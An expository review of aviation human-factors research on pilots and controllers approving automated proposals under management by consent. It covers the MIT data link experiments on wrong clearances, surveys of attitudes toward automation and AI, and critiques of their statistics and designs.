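# When Pilots and Controllers Fail at Approving Automated Proposals: The Experimental Evidence

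## What management by consent asks of a pilot or controller

Under management by consent, an automated system proposes an action and may carry it out only after a person explicitly approves. The main alternative is management by exception, in which the system acts on its own unless the person stops or overrides it. Both matter in aviation, where computers now do much of the routine flying and pilots supervise them. Since the late 1980s, researchers have put pilots and air traffic controllers in simulators, given them proposals that were sometimes deliberately wrong, and recorded which ones they approved.

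Charles Billings, of NASA's Ames Research Center, defined management by consent and management by exception in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). Under consent, automation works alone once it has its goals, but it needs its manager's agreement before it begins a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Billings knew of no earlier case in aircraft automation. Under exception, the automation can do everything the mission requires, and does it unless the pilot objects. Flight computers of the day could already conduct a whole trip that way.

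Billings argued that consent keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do and gives them a chance to intervene. He expected it to become more important as "smart" decision aids arrived, because people would have to watch such systems closely for a long time. But he insisted that the consent be informed, and he called for research on how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory". Pressing an approval button could easily become a task that exists only to prove pilots are still present in the cockpit, and Billings warned that pilots resent such tasks and find ways around them.

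The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank included approval in a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of work on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the version reprinted in the National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), the person does everything at level 1 and the computer ignores the person at level 10. Management by consent is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The mildest form of management by exception is level 6, where the computer carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

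The scale doesn't specify how the person should decide. Dekker and Woods (1999) made that criticism of management by exception in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, and it applies equally to level 5. At that level the automation acts "if the human approves", and approving takes a good deal of mental work. Understanding that work requires some knowledge of how aircraft receive their instructions.

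### Clearances and the flight management system

A clearance is an air traffic controller's authorization to fly a given route, altitude or speed. Controllers often have to change a clearance during the flight, which is called a clearance amendment. When an amendment is given by voice, the controller reads it over the radio while a pilot writes it down. The pilot then reads it back, and they resolve any discrepancy. A correct readback counts as acceptance.

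Pilots can misunderstand instructions given by voice radio. In February 1989, the crew of a Boeing 747 approaching Kuala Lumpur was told to descend to 2,400 feet but understood the instruction as 400 feet. The aircraft hit a hillside, killing everyone aboard, according to *Get it in writing*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA.

Data link replaces spoken messages with digital ones. *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) describes an MIT simulator in which a light and a recorded voice announced each message, and the pilot pressed a key to accept or reject it. The text stayed available on a screen, so the pilot didn't have to remember strings of numbers.

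After pilots accept a clearance, they still have to make the aircraft follow it. Before leaving the gate, they type the planned route into the flight management system (FMS), an onboard computer that stores the route, estimates fuel use and arrival times, and supplies the route for a moving map. With the right autopilot modes on, the FMS guides the aircraft along the stored route both horizontally and vertically. After an amendment, the crew must either reprogram that route or steer using simpler autopilot settings.

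With autoloading, the clearance goes from the data link into the FMS without the pilot typing it in. The FMS works out the new route and holds it for approval. In Hahn and Hansman's simulator, the pilot could then approve and execute the amendment with two keystrokes. Before doing so, the pilot has to judge separately whether the human controller's clearance is a good idea and whether the FMS's version of it matches what the pilot has in mind.

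### Two aircraft on converging paths

A controller's main task is to keep aircraft safely apart. When two aircraft are on converging paths, the controller projects both tracks forward and judges whether they will pass closer than the rules allow. If so, the controller chooses a maneuver for one of them, such as a turn or a climb, and makes sure it will not send that aircraft toward a third aircraft. The controller then issues the instruction as a clearance amendment, listens to the readback, and watches the aircraft comply.

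In 1997 the National Research Council described American air traffic control as still largely manual, with automation limited to such things as conflict warnings. The council expected this to change because traffic was growing and it did not think hiring more controllers for ever smaller pieces of airspace would solve the problem. Billings had already extended his principles to air traffic management in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996). Under management by consent, software projects the paths of two aircraft, picks a maneuver that would keep them apart, and shows it to the controller as a resolution advisory. The controller then accepts or rejects it.

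### One clearance from arrival to execution

Hahn and Hansman give an example of how an amended clearance is worded. It tells the crew to fly direct to the Hartford radio beacon and then direct to the Boston beacon, cross Boston at 7,000 feet and 210 knots, and expect guidance from there to runway 27. Suppose it goes to a crew for whom this route makes sense.

First, the message has to arrive intact. Data link prevents many of the mishearing and copying errors that can occur at this step. But a crew busy with something else can overlook a silent message, so a light and a recorded voice alert them to it.

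Next the pilot has to understand the proposal, which mostly means picturing the route the words describe. Divya Chandra surveyed airline pilots about this for an MIT thesis, *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft* (1989). They said they misunderstood the names of unfamiliar points, confused numbers such as altitudes, and lost track of the order of changes in long messages. A display that draws the new route on the map does part of this step for them.

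A pilot who understands a clearance perfectly can still fail to compare it with the situation, such as whether there is a thunderstorm on the way to Hartford or whether the route leads to the right airport. In one of Hahn and Hansman's scenarios, a crew bound for Washington National received a clearance to expect runway 13, which that airport does not have. The wording was clear and the format correct, so only a pilot who checked the clearance against the destination would find the fault. Later researchers call this kind of fault, where the clearance itself is inappropriate or impossible, a goal conflict.

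The pilot must then predict what the automation will do after approval. A sound clearance can still produce the wrong result, which is called an implementation conflict. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written for the US Air Force, gives an example. Some flight computers delete every altitude restriction in the stored route when the crew changes the landing runway. A crew using one of these who entered the Boston crossing altitude first and the change to runway 27 second would lose the 7,000-foot restriction, with no sign of the problem in the text of the clearance.

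Pilots can also get this step wrong with their own commands. Olson cites the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. Its crew meant to set a descent path of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

A pilot approves a proposal by pressing a key. Pressing it out of habit, without making the comparison and the prediction, is uncritical approval. The opposite failure is rejecting a sound proposal. Pilots also do not always finish evaluating a proposal before they approve it. When time was short, the pilots in Chandra's simulator often entered and executed the part of the amendment they needed immediately and evaluated the rest afterwards. This seems sensible, but the aircraft is then flying the new clearance before anyone has checked all of it.

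That leaves pilots to monitor the automation. According to Olson's review, pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved away from scanning all their instruments. They tend to check the indications they expect to change, so they are likely to overlook anything else the automation does, such as deleting the altitude restriction. Delay makes this worse, because an entry made before takeoff may not take effect until hours into the flight.

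Even a pilot who notices trouble must still work out its cause and the remedy. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew felt something resisting their controls but could not identify it, and 264 people died in the crash.

A controller judging a resolution advisory goes through much the same steps, but has to predict the future positions of several aircraft and needs their pilots to cooperate.

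### How experimenters score an approval

Most of these steps happen in the operator's head, and an experimenter can observe little more than key presses and speech. So experimenters usually plant an error in a proposal and note when the operator objects. An objection before approval counts as an early detection, an objection only after approval as a late detection, and no objection as a miss.

The exact boundaries vary between studies. Hahn and Hansman counted a detection as early only if the pilot rejected the clearance before reading it back or programming it. Chandra counted a detection as early if it came before the pilot accepted the clearance, and as late only if the pilot identified the problem before the next scheduled clearance, which she delayed for about four to five minutes. Any such cutoff somewhat inflates the number of misses, since a few pilots might have caught the error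 a minute later. Hahn and Hansman, who also had to send the next clearance after a fixed interval to keep the flight going, acknowledged this possible bias in their results.

An operator who rejects every proposal will never miss an error, so a measure of performance must count false rejections, which are refusals of sound proposals, as well as misses. Suppose two controllers each see twenty proposals, four of them wrong. Both reject all four wrong ones, but one also rejects four of the sixteen sound ones. Both detect 100 percent of the errors, but their false rejection rates are zero and 25 percent. In ordinary flying, the large majority of proposals seem to be sound. The pilots in Chandra's survey said they rejected only 5 to 10 percent of clearances, so a suspicious pilot has many more chances to reject a sound proposal than to catch a wrong one.

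The scoring also depends on the planted error being clearly an error. In one type of error that Hahn and Hansman tested, the clearance sent the aircraft to a point that made no sense for its route. This happened when they gave the Hartford routing to a crew already approaching a different beacon on the way to Boston. They had to leave those cases out of their analysis of routing errors because controllers at busy airports often send aircraft on seemingly illogical detours to space them out. One pilot said that crews flying into New York "expect anything". A pilot who accepts such a clearance may therefore be drawing on experience.

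A miss is the hardest score to interpret because a person can approve a bad proposal even after checking it. Olson reports a simulator study in which the information that revealed the error was on a particular page of the flight computer. Nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened that page still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Others may never have opened the page. Both groups get the same score, although the first group needs a better display and the second needs a reason to open the page.

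A third possibility is that the pilot saw the problem and said nothing, perhaps intending to ask for a way around the weather later. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs evidence from before the key press, such as a record of which pages the pilot opened.

### Workload and time pressure

Experimenters also change the conditions under which people approve proposals, such as workload, which is the attention and effort that a person's tasks demand at a given moment. They can raise workload by adding traffic, messages or an extra task. Chandra gave her pilots an on-screen meter that drifted out of range at random, and they had to bring it back with a mouse whenever flying left them free. Researchers usually measure workload by asking people to rate it. Chandra's pilots filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard set of rating scales, after every scenario.

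Time pressure means having less time to decide than a proper check would take. An experimenter can create it by setting a deadline for the answer or by sending the proposal shortly before the aircraft must act on it. In one of Chandra's scripts, the controller sent an amendment when the aircraft was about ten nautical miles from the beacon it was heading for. At 300 knots, that leaves about two minutes, and sending it at five miles would leave about one.

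The two often rise together in real flying. Billings noted that automation may reduce the work in cruise, when there is already little to do, and add to it during climb and descent. Chandra described how, when a two-person crew reprograms the FMS near an airport, one pilot types while the other flies, and neither is free to look outside for other aircraft. Some airlines therefore prohibited reprogramming at low altitude. Yet according to Billings, controllers change the clearance most often during the descent toward an airport.

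## What pilots and controllers say they prefer

Billings argued for management by consent from the designer's point of view. In the late 1990s Wesley Olson, who later wrote the Air Force review, and Nadine Sarter, a human-factors researcher, asked airline pilots whether they preferred management by consent, management by exception or full automation. They also asked about the pilots' experience with automation in flight. They presented the work at a conference in 1998 and published an article in 2000 with answers from 206 pilots.

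Free flight, a proposal for increasing the efficiency and capacity of air traffic, was making the question more pressing. Crews would choose their own routes and altitudes, and the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes pilots as also taking on more of the responsibility for staying clear of other traffic. Pilots can't do that by looking out of the window, so free flight would have needed new planning and collision-avoidance software in the cockpit. A pilot would then have faced much the same choice as a controller with a resolution advisory.

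The pilots strongly preferred consent, and they most often gave control as their main reason. Olson's review suggests why control matters so much to them. A captain is legally and morally responsible for the flight, but automation that acts on its own authority can leave the captain answerable for something he or she could not stop. Olson calls this a double bind and cites research from several fields linking it to poor performance. In principle, consent removes the bind because nothing happens without the captain's agreement, but in practice this depends on whether the captain understood what he or she agreed to.

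### Giving up approval when busy

The pilots' preferences shifted from management by consent toward management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not very critical.

The pilots' wish to give up approval is easy to defend when a mistake would do little harm. It is harder to defend when they are hurried or overloaded, because that is when they are least able to check what the automation is doing.

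Olson summarizes research showing that people under time pressure use less of the available information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. High workload has a similar effect, known as cognitive tunneling, in which people concentrate on a few conspicuous cues and ignore the rest. Olson's example of time pressure is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected clearance for a straight-in approach, which left them short of time. The controller then cleared them to a point called Rozo, but they entered "R" in the flight computer, and "R" was a different beacon near Bogotá. The computer had no function for confirming that they intended to turn away from their destination. The crew took almost a minute to realize that the aircraft was off course, and it hit a mountain.

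Still, the pilots' answer is defensible, because approval takes time and the delay is sometimes the greater danger. If a pilot is too busy to look at a proposal, nothing happens under consent, which is harmful if the proposal was sound. Under exception the automation goes ahead, which is harmful if the proposal was wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the proposal is wrong, *W* the harm from carrying out a wrong one and *D* the harm from failing to carry out a sound one. Exception is then better when *pW* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, exception is better unless carrying out a wrong proposal does more than 19 times as much harm as missing a sound one.

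A pilot would need a fair idea of *p* to make that choice well, and *p* is hard to know for a new system. A busy pilot may also press the approval key without looking at the proposal, instead of ignoring it. The aircraft then does what it would have done under exception, but the record contains a human approval.

Under management by exception, the pilot can step in as a safeguard, but only after noticing what the automation is doing and only if able to stop it. The same survey gives reason to doubt both. Of the pilots who answered, 78.2 percent had been surprised by automation at least once in their careers. That figure does not measure how often surprises happen or how dangerous they are, but it suggests that most pilots knew from experience that they could not always predict their equipment.

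Substantial numbers also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. Both can be true, since a pilot may override one system by accident and struggle to override another on purpose. Olson cites a study of pilots who flew aircraft with computerized displays, in which more than 75 percent of the reported override problems involved reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control. Switching off the autopilot is quick, but the pilot must then fly by hand, which is not always a solution. Olson gives the example of automatic landings in very poor visibility, which demand more precision than a human pilot can manage. The pilot then has to reprogram the automation, which takes time and attention the pilot may not have.

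A pilot who chooses management by exception because of a high workload is relying on being able to intervene, which often requires more programming. The shift toward exception makes most sense for actions that are easy to reverse. For other actions, approval may be the pilot's last chance to object without much effort.

### Where controllers draw the line

Researchers have also surveyed controllers to find out how much automation they would accept before refusing to work with it. Bekier calls this threshold the tipping point in the doctoral thesis *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*. Controllers reached it when the automation took decision-making away from them. Trust in automation and job satisfaction, the usual explanations, accounted for only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation.

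Bekier repeated the test with people who were not controllers and found the tipping point at the same level. They had no career in air traffic control to protect, so the reluctance to hand over a decision seems to come from something more general than professional pride or fear for jobs.

In an Australian online survey (Langford, Kille and colleagues, 2022), current and former controllers were also more likely to accept tools that assisted them than tools that took over their decisions and authority.

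Management by consent falls on the acceptable side of this line only if approving the software's solution counts as deciding. A controller can reject a resolution advisory, but by then the software has already found the conflict, compared the possible maneuvers and picked one. Controllers may want to do that work themselves as well as make the final decision.

In *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) interviewed 20 controllers at one European air navigation provider, with an average of about 15 years in the job. The controllers mostly said they were motivated by radar work, the challenge, and detecting and resolving conflicts. Their most common complaint was having no traffic. The researchers concluded that providers would meet less resistance if they automated routine coordination and flight data handling and left conflict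 resolution to people. A resolution advisory does nearly the opposite, since it works out how to resolve the conflict.

All 20 also said that automation could not do the core tasks of their job better than a human. Bekier and colleagues concede that the question was leading, and the controllers were volunteers from a single provider in 2011. Their unanimous answer is weak evidence of what software could do even then, but better evidence of the attitude these controllers would have had towards a computer's advice.

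In the interviews, controllers also described what they wanted from a new tool. Of their answers, 52.9 percent were about user-friendliness and about a quarter were about quality, which included accuracy and false alarms. Bekier and colleagues think controllers almost took reliability for granted. If so, their wishes are a poor guide to designing a tool that will sometimes be wrong, because a tool that is easy to use can be hard to check. For example, a tidy display with one recommended turn is easy to use, but it may leave out the information a controller needs to recognize that the turn is a bad one.

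This conflict may explain a result in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, a study in which experienced controllers and students gave their views on AI-generated solutions to traffic conflicts. One version, BlackBox, gave a single clear solution with details of the trajectory. Another, HeatMap, highlighted potential conflicts visually. The students generally liked the heat map. The experts ended up favoring the black box, partly because it was simple and resembled the tools they already had, and they worried that the heat map would clutter the screen. They may well have been right about the clutter, but we can't tell from their preference alone which version would have helped them catch a bad solution.

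The experts were generally hesitant about the AI's solutions. They feared losing time and control and being "out of the loop", even though the AI only gave advice. They also said that the algorithms did not fully capture their strategies, such as spreading delays and detours across several flights. Closer imitation may not be enough, since controllers in an earlier project rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own past solutions, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

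### Recent attitudes to AI in the cockpit

Surveys in the 1990s covered automation that followed fixed rules. More recent ones cover AI, and the answers have changed less than one might expect.

Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reported a European Union Aviation Safety Agency survey of 231 aviation professionals that closed in January 2024. The respondents included pilots and many other kinds of aviation professionals, all with some connection to AI. They rated their comfort, trust and acceptance in eight hypothetical cases on a seven-point scale.

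One case is close to a pure test of management by exception. An AI system monitors the approach to landing, and if it calculates that the landing is likely to fail, it sounds a warning and starts a go-around, abandoning the landing and climbing away. The pilot can override it. Of the 188 people who answered the question on acceptance, 50.0 percent leaned toward accepting this, 34.0 percent leaned against and the rest had no opinion. This split is roughly consistent with Olson and Sarter's results, since a go-around combines high time pressure, which moved their pilots toward management by exception, with high stakes, which did not.

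More respondents trusted the system than accepted it, with 59.0 percent having at least some confidence that it would be as safe as manual flying. The gap is approximate because the two questions had slightly different numbers of answers, but some respondents seem to have thought the system safe enough and still not wanted it. The objectors' comments fit that reading, since they most often asked for human oversight and next most often raised accountability. Others said that a pilot may have good reason to continue an approach when one measurement is outside its limit, so an automatic system could cause unnecessary go-arounds.

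Berlenga's respondents were least comfortable with a case in which AI took over their role in air traffic control. They expected to lose their skills and then be unable to recover if the technology failed. A case in which AI worked alongside a human had the second-highest rating of the eight cases. But the agency did not offer respondents both an automatic version of the go-around system and one that needed approval, so the survey can't show how many of those who accepted the automatic version would have preferred to approve the maneuver themselves.

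Pilots' organizations have taken a firmer position. In December 2025, the European and international federations of pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, published a joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, which would allow AI to present options to a pilot but "never a fixed outcome". The pilot would choose an option, or none, and start any action. The system would also have to show how it selected the options and its confidence in them.

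This is stricter than ordinary management by consent. A system that displays one route and an approval key keeps the pilot in charge of execution but offers only one outcome to accept or refuse. The federations mainly argue that as long as pilots remain accountable for the result, they need a matching degree of control and understanding. They also warn that shared authority could tempt people to act to shift the blame rather than to get the best outcome. This is a serious argument about who should decide, but it doesn't address how often pilots would choose the wrong option from a list. A position paper is also not a poll of the members.

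The newest survey, *When self-control is no longer a protective factor* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covered 76 pilots and 34 flight instructors from one airline, along with 179 students. It is less useful on this question because it measured broad worries, such as relying too much on AI, rather than views on who should approve what. Students with more self-control had less negative attitudes to AI, but the researchers found no such link among the pilots, so findings about the general public may not apply to pilots.

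### Whether the preferred arrangement is safer

Across three decades, most of these groups have wanted the human to keep the decision. This preference shouldn't be dismissed as conservatism, because pilots and controllers know things about their work that designers don't. But none of these surveys measured whether people catch more errors under the arrangement they prefer.

One reason to be cautious about pilots' and controllers' opinions is that a pilot who approves a faulty clearance and comes to no harm will probably never find out. Operators remember surprises and awkward overrides but not the mistakes they never noticed, so they can easily overestimate how well their own approval works. Their display preferences call for the same caution. Pilots in the MIT experiments preferred graphical and autoloaded clearances, but whether they found more of the errors in them is a separate question.

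Preferences also change with experience. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, 40 people trained on a computer-based air traffic control program, then did one exercise with automated help and one without. After working with the automation, they were willing to accept less of it than before. Olson and Sarter's pilots answered a questionnaire, and their answers might have changed after a few weeks of flying under each strategy.

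Olson and Sarter's survey suggested that the type of conflict, goal or implementation, might affect whether pilots notice it. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), they tested this by giving pilots clearances that contained both types.

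## Two MIT experiments on wrong clearances sent by data link

Before Olson and Sarter ran their experiment, two experiments at MIT had measured how often pilots accept wrong clearances. Chandra reported the first in 1989, and Hahn and Hansman reported a follow-up in 1992. Pilots in both liked having new routes drawn on the map and loaded for them. The worry was that pilots with so little left to do might stop thinking about what the clearance meant.

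### Six pilots over Denver

Chandra mainly wanted to know how quickly pilots could handle an amendment, but she also planted errors to see whether they stayed aware of what they were accepting. Her simulator reproduced the main displays of the Boeing 757 and 767 on computer screens. Six airline pilots who flew those aircraft each used it for five or six hours.

The pilots flew nine scenarios around Denver. Each scenario had three planned amendments, one of which was wrong. Some of the wrong amendments led through dangerous weather, either immediately or further along the route. Others cleared the aircraft to Colorado Springs instead of Denver, started the landing approach from a point that wasn't part of it, or set an altitude for crossing a point that was no longer on the route. Chandra told the pilots to expect bad weather and more amendments than usual, but not that any of the amendments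 would be unacceptable.

Each pilot flew three scenarios with each delivery method. With voice, the pilot followed the usual radio procedure, including the readback, and then typed the amendment into the FMS. With text, the amendment appeared on the FMS screen, and the pilot pressed a key meaning "will comply" instead of reading it back, then typed in the new route. With graphics, the pilot saw the same text, but the FMS had already loaded the route and drawn it on the map as a dashed line. After accepting the amendment, the pilot put the route into effect with one keystroke.

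| Delivery | Early detections | Late detections | Misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 4 | 14 | 1 | 19 |
| Text | 5 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| Graphics | 7 | 10 | 4 | 21 |

The table lists 60 wrong amendments, a few more than if each scenario had contained one. In 44 of the 60 cases (73 percent), the pilot did not recognize the problem before accepting the amendment. The pilots caught 36 of those 44 afterwards and missed 8 altogether. Approval was therefore a poor barrier, and most of the errors that passed it were caught because the pilots kept thinking about the clearance after accepting it.

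When pilots detected an error late, they typically did so slightly after they would have finished entering a correct amendment. The delay was about the same for all three delivery methods, but with graphics the pilots had nothing to type, so they put new routes into effect much sooner. A wrong clearance accepted with graphics was therefore probably in force for longer before the pilot objected.

Some of the 44 acceptances may not have been oversights. A few pilots told Chandra that they wouldn't necessarily react at once to a problem they saw coming, because near an airport they expected the controller to amend the clearance again before the problem mattered. Such a pilot could knowingly accept a route with a storm at the far end, and this would be scored as a late detection or even a miss.

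Chandra also noticed that the pilots trusted the graphical display to very different degrees. Some always checked their paper charts before accepting, to make sure the line on the map matched the text. Others accepted first and checked afterwards. Some never looked at the charts, which comes close to uncritical approval, but she didn't report whether these pilots were the ones who missed errors.

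### What the Denver experiment could not separate

Graphics produced the most early detections and also the most misses. This may be because a picture makes some errors obvious at a glance, while autoloading removes the typing that would make the pilot look at the clearance again. Of the errors pilots missed when accepting a clearance, they later caught 26 of 30 when they had to type in the route and 10 of 14 when they didn't, which fits this explanation.

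These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. The difference would have nearly disappeared if pilots had missed two fewer errors with graphics and one more with voice. The comparison of late detections also isn't quite fair, because pilots using graphics had already caught more of the errors at the start, and the remaining ones may have been harder to detect.

The main problem is that Chandra changed several things at once, which more pilots would not have fixed. Pilots read back and typed in voice clearances, typed in text clearances without reading them back, and did neither with graphical clearances, which loaded automatically. So a difference between voice and text could be due to the medium or to the missing readback, and a difference between text and graphics could be due to the picture or to the autoloading.

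Chandra concluded that neither text nor graphics had compromised the pilots' awareness. Hahn and Hansman suspected from the same results that automation and the loss of the readback might have made detection worse. Sixty cases were too few to show who was right, so Hahn and Hansman designed a new experiment.

### A flight to LaGuardia

In the new experiment, a clearance could again arrive by voice, text or graphics, but now the FMS could load it automatically in all three cases, or the pilot could type it in. Hahn and Hansman also varied whether the pilot had to read it back. This made twelve combinations, but to save time they tested typing without a readback only with voice clearances, leaving ten. Nine Boeing 757 and 767 pilots from one airline each flew ten scenarios, one for each combination.

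Unlike Chandra's, the graphical display contained no text message. A new route flashed green and orange on the map, a new altitude appeared on the altimeter, and a new speed appeared on the airspeed indicator.

Hahn and Hansman started from the idea that a pilot's awareness depends on how many times the pilot reviews a clearance. A pilot who accepts an autoloaded clearance reviews it once. Reading it back adds another review, and so does typing it in. By this reasoning, pilots should catch the most errors with the traditional procedure, which includes both.

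Each scenario took about twenty minutes and began during the descent, about 120 nautical miles from the airport. Two of its five amendments were wrong. One led into bad weather, and the other had a routing error. One researcher sat beside the pilot as the other crew member, and another played the controller.

One scenario began over Albany at 18,000 feet, with the aircraft bound for LaGuardia airport in New York. The first amendment was sound and sent the aircraft direct to the Kingston radio beacon, then to LaGuardia to land on runway 22. The recorded airport information then announced a change of runway. Soon afterwards the controller sent a new route via the beacons at Pawling and Bridgeport, followed by an approach to runway 31. The runway change gave the pilot reason to expect a new route, but this one led straight into a line of thunderstorms.

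A pilot who rejected the clearance received a better one, through Kingston to the Deer Park beacon. A pilot who accepted it flew into the storm and, on reaching Pawling, received an amendment that also led to Deer Park.

The routing error came about ten miles before Deer Park. The controller told the pilot to fly direct to a point called DIALS, descend to 2,500 feet and make the localizer approach to runway 31. A localizer is a radio beam that marks the extended centerline of a runway, and the aircraft has to join it at a workable angle. DIALS belongs to a different approach to runway 31, which pilots fly by sight. It lies southwest of the airport, well away from the beam, so the route had a gap that the aircraft could not properly fly. To notice this, the pilot had to know or look up which points went with which approach. Whatever the pilot did, the last amendment gave the correct point,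 FABRY, and the scenario ended there.

Hahn and Hansman planned 180 wrong amendments. Simulator faults, scheduling problems and departures from the procedure reduced that to 163, of which 83 concerned weather and 80 concerned routing. They then excluded the 28 illogical detours, which pilots could reasonably have taken for ordinary spacing, leaving 52 routing errors.

### Storms were easier to catch than wrong routes

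Pilots detected 96 percent of the weather errors but only 55 percent of the routing errors. They were also much more likely to object immediately to a weather error. Hahn and Hansman found both differences statistically significant at the 99 percent level.

The display is probably part of the reason. The weather radar appeared on the same map as the route, so a pilot could see whether the route crossed a storm, but no display marked DIALS as the wrong point. The researchers also observed that pilots took aggressive responsibility for avoiding storms, but knew that a controller might have reasons for an odd route that they couldn't see from the cockpit. Rejecting an odd route therefore meant suspecting that the controller had made a mistake, while rejecting a route into a storm took only confidence in the radar. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the weather errors were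 both easier to see and more obviously the pilot's responsibility.

Graphics helped with both kinds of error, and they helped most with how soon pilots objected.

| Delivery | All errors detected | Weather errors detected immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics | 91% | 100% |
| Text | 78% | 52% |
| Voice | 76% | 56% |

The three methods did not differ significantly in overall detection, but graphics had a statistically significant advantage in immediate detection, both for weather errors and for all errors together. The graphical display drew the proposed route over the radar picture, so the pilot only had to notice a line running through a patch of yellow or red. With text or voice, the pilot had to imagine the line first, and in nearly half of the weather cases had not objected before starting to read back, program or accept the clearance. Pilots caught almost all of these errors later,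 when the route they had just processed was on the map with the storm. Across the three methods, they missed only 3 of 83 weather errors.

Text did no better than voice, even though a lasting message relieves the pilot's working memory, as Helleberg and Wickens point out. A pilot could remember every word of the clearance to DIALS and still not realize that DIALS was in the wrong place.

Hahn and Hansman reported that graphics were significantly better than voice for routing errors, but not significantly better than text. To test this, they counted the pilots who did better under each condition and ignored ties. In their worked example, on immediate detection of routing errors, six pilots did better with graphics, one did better with voice and two tied. They counted this as significant at the 95 percent level.

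That standard is too lenient. If the two methods were equally good, at least six of the seven pilots would favor graphics by chance one time in sixteen (about 6 percent). The usual test would double that figure, because voice could just as easily have done better by chance. So the advantage of graphics for routing errors is likely but not established. The difference between weather and routing errors is much larger, as is the difference in immediate detection of storms (100 percent versus about 54 percent), and neither depends on which standard is used.

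Four pilots ranked text first and four ranked graphics first. They liked that graphics showed at once where a clearance would take them, but complained that they had to search several instruments for the rest of it, and that altitude restrictions and runway changes were easy to overlook. Text kept everything in one place. Eight of the nine wanted both together, and one said the combination would give "redundancy like a readback".

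This suggestion is sensible, and Hahn and Hansman endorsed it, but it doesn't guarantee that pilots will catch errors. Chandra's graphical mode showed a text message along with the picture, and her pilots still accepted 14 of 21 wrong amendments before they noticed anything wrong. The two experiments used different errors and different symbols, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable, but including the text clearly didn't make Chandra's pilots read it critically before they pressed the key.

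### Whether typing gets in the way

With autoloading, pilots detected 64 percent of the routing errors, compared with 42 percent when they typed the route into the FMS themselves. This went against the idea that more reviews mean more awareness. The procedure made no significant difference for weather errors, since pilots caught nearly all of them either way.

Hahn and Hansman concluded that the kind of review matters more than the number of reviews. A pilot typing a waypoint's name attends to its spelling and its position in the list, and can enter it correctly without considering whether the aircraft should go there. In their view, typing took time and attention that the pilot needed to judge the route as a whole. Pilots took much longer over an amendment when they entered it by hand, and some said that autoloading left them more time to evaluate a clearance. This supports the explanation,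 although people are not always right about what helps them.

The first difficulty is that the sample was small. The percentages correspond to roughly 20 detections out of 31 with autoloading and 9 out of 21 with typing. Four more detections among the typed clearances would have nearly closed the gap, and Hahn and Hansman say they had too little data to confirm the difference statistically.

The keyboard is another problem, because the simulator's FMS ran on an ordinary IBM personal computer with a layout unlike the one in the aircraft. Hahn and Hansman acknowledged that this probably put manual entry at a disadvantage. Chandra's thesis, which also used an IBM computer, shows how serious that could be. Selecting a line on the screen took one button press in the real aircraft but two steps in her simulator. Older pilots in particular struggled with this, and an experimenter had to stay in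 the room to help with the programming.

An unfamiliar keyboard would also take up attention, so it could produce the same result, but its effect would largely vanish in a real cockpit, where pilots have used the keyboard for years. A fair test would give pilots the keyboard they know. A weaker test would check whether the gap between typing and autoloading narrowed over the ten flights, as pilots got used to the simulator. Hahn and Hansman reported neither test, so their result doesn't show how much typing hinders an experienced pilot.

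The design may also have exaggerated the gap between typing and autoloading. Because Hahn and Hansman tested typing without a readback only with voice, half of the planned flights with typing used voice, compared with a third of those with autoloading. Pilots seem to have caught the fewest routing errors with voice, so some of the disadvantage that Hahn and Hansman attributed to typing may have come from voice.

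The scoring may have skewed the results in the same direction, because Hahn and Hansman used a fixed cutoff for late detections. A pilot who spent most of the interval typing had less time left to look at the result and notice that something was wrong. Hahn and Hansman assumed instead that the cutoff affected all conditions equally.

Apart from any effect on attention, autoloading may also have helped by showing pilots the route on the map sooner. The map displayed whatever route was in the FMS, and autoloading a route was presumably faster than typing it. Pilots would then have gotten some of the benefit of graphical delivery even when the clearance itself came by voice or text.

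The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. Typing showed no sign of helping pilots find errors, which is good evidence against the simple claim that it keeps them alert. There is only weak evidence that removing the typing improves detection. Chandra's late detections tended in the opposite direction, and Olson and Sarter's experiment later found that autoloading made detection worse.

### What reading the clearance back did

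When a controller gives a clearance by voice, the pilot's readback lets the controller check that the pilot heard it correctly. Data link makes this largely unnecessary because the controller's exact words are on the screen. Hahn and Hansman were interested in a side effect of readbacks, which is that saying a clearance aloud makes the pilot go through it once more.

Readback appeared to improve detection of routing errors when the FMS loaded the route but to reduce it when the pilot typed the route in. Neither effect was statistically significant, and readback made no measurable difference for weather errors. Hahn and Hansman suggested that readback may prompt pilots to look more closely at a clearance they would otherwise accept with a couple of keystrokes. Typing may already be so demanding that a readback only adds to the load. The data are consistent with this explanation, but also with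 chance. In the published version of the work, *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) wrote that readback "appears to have value" but that the sample was too small for a definite conclusion.

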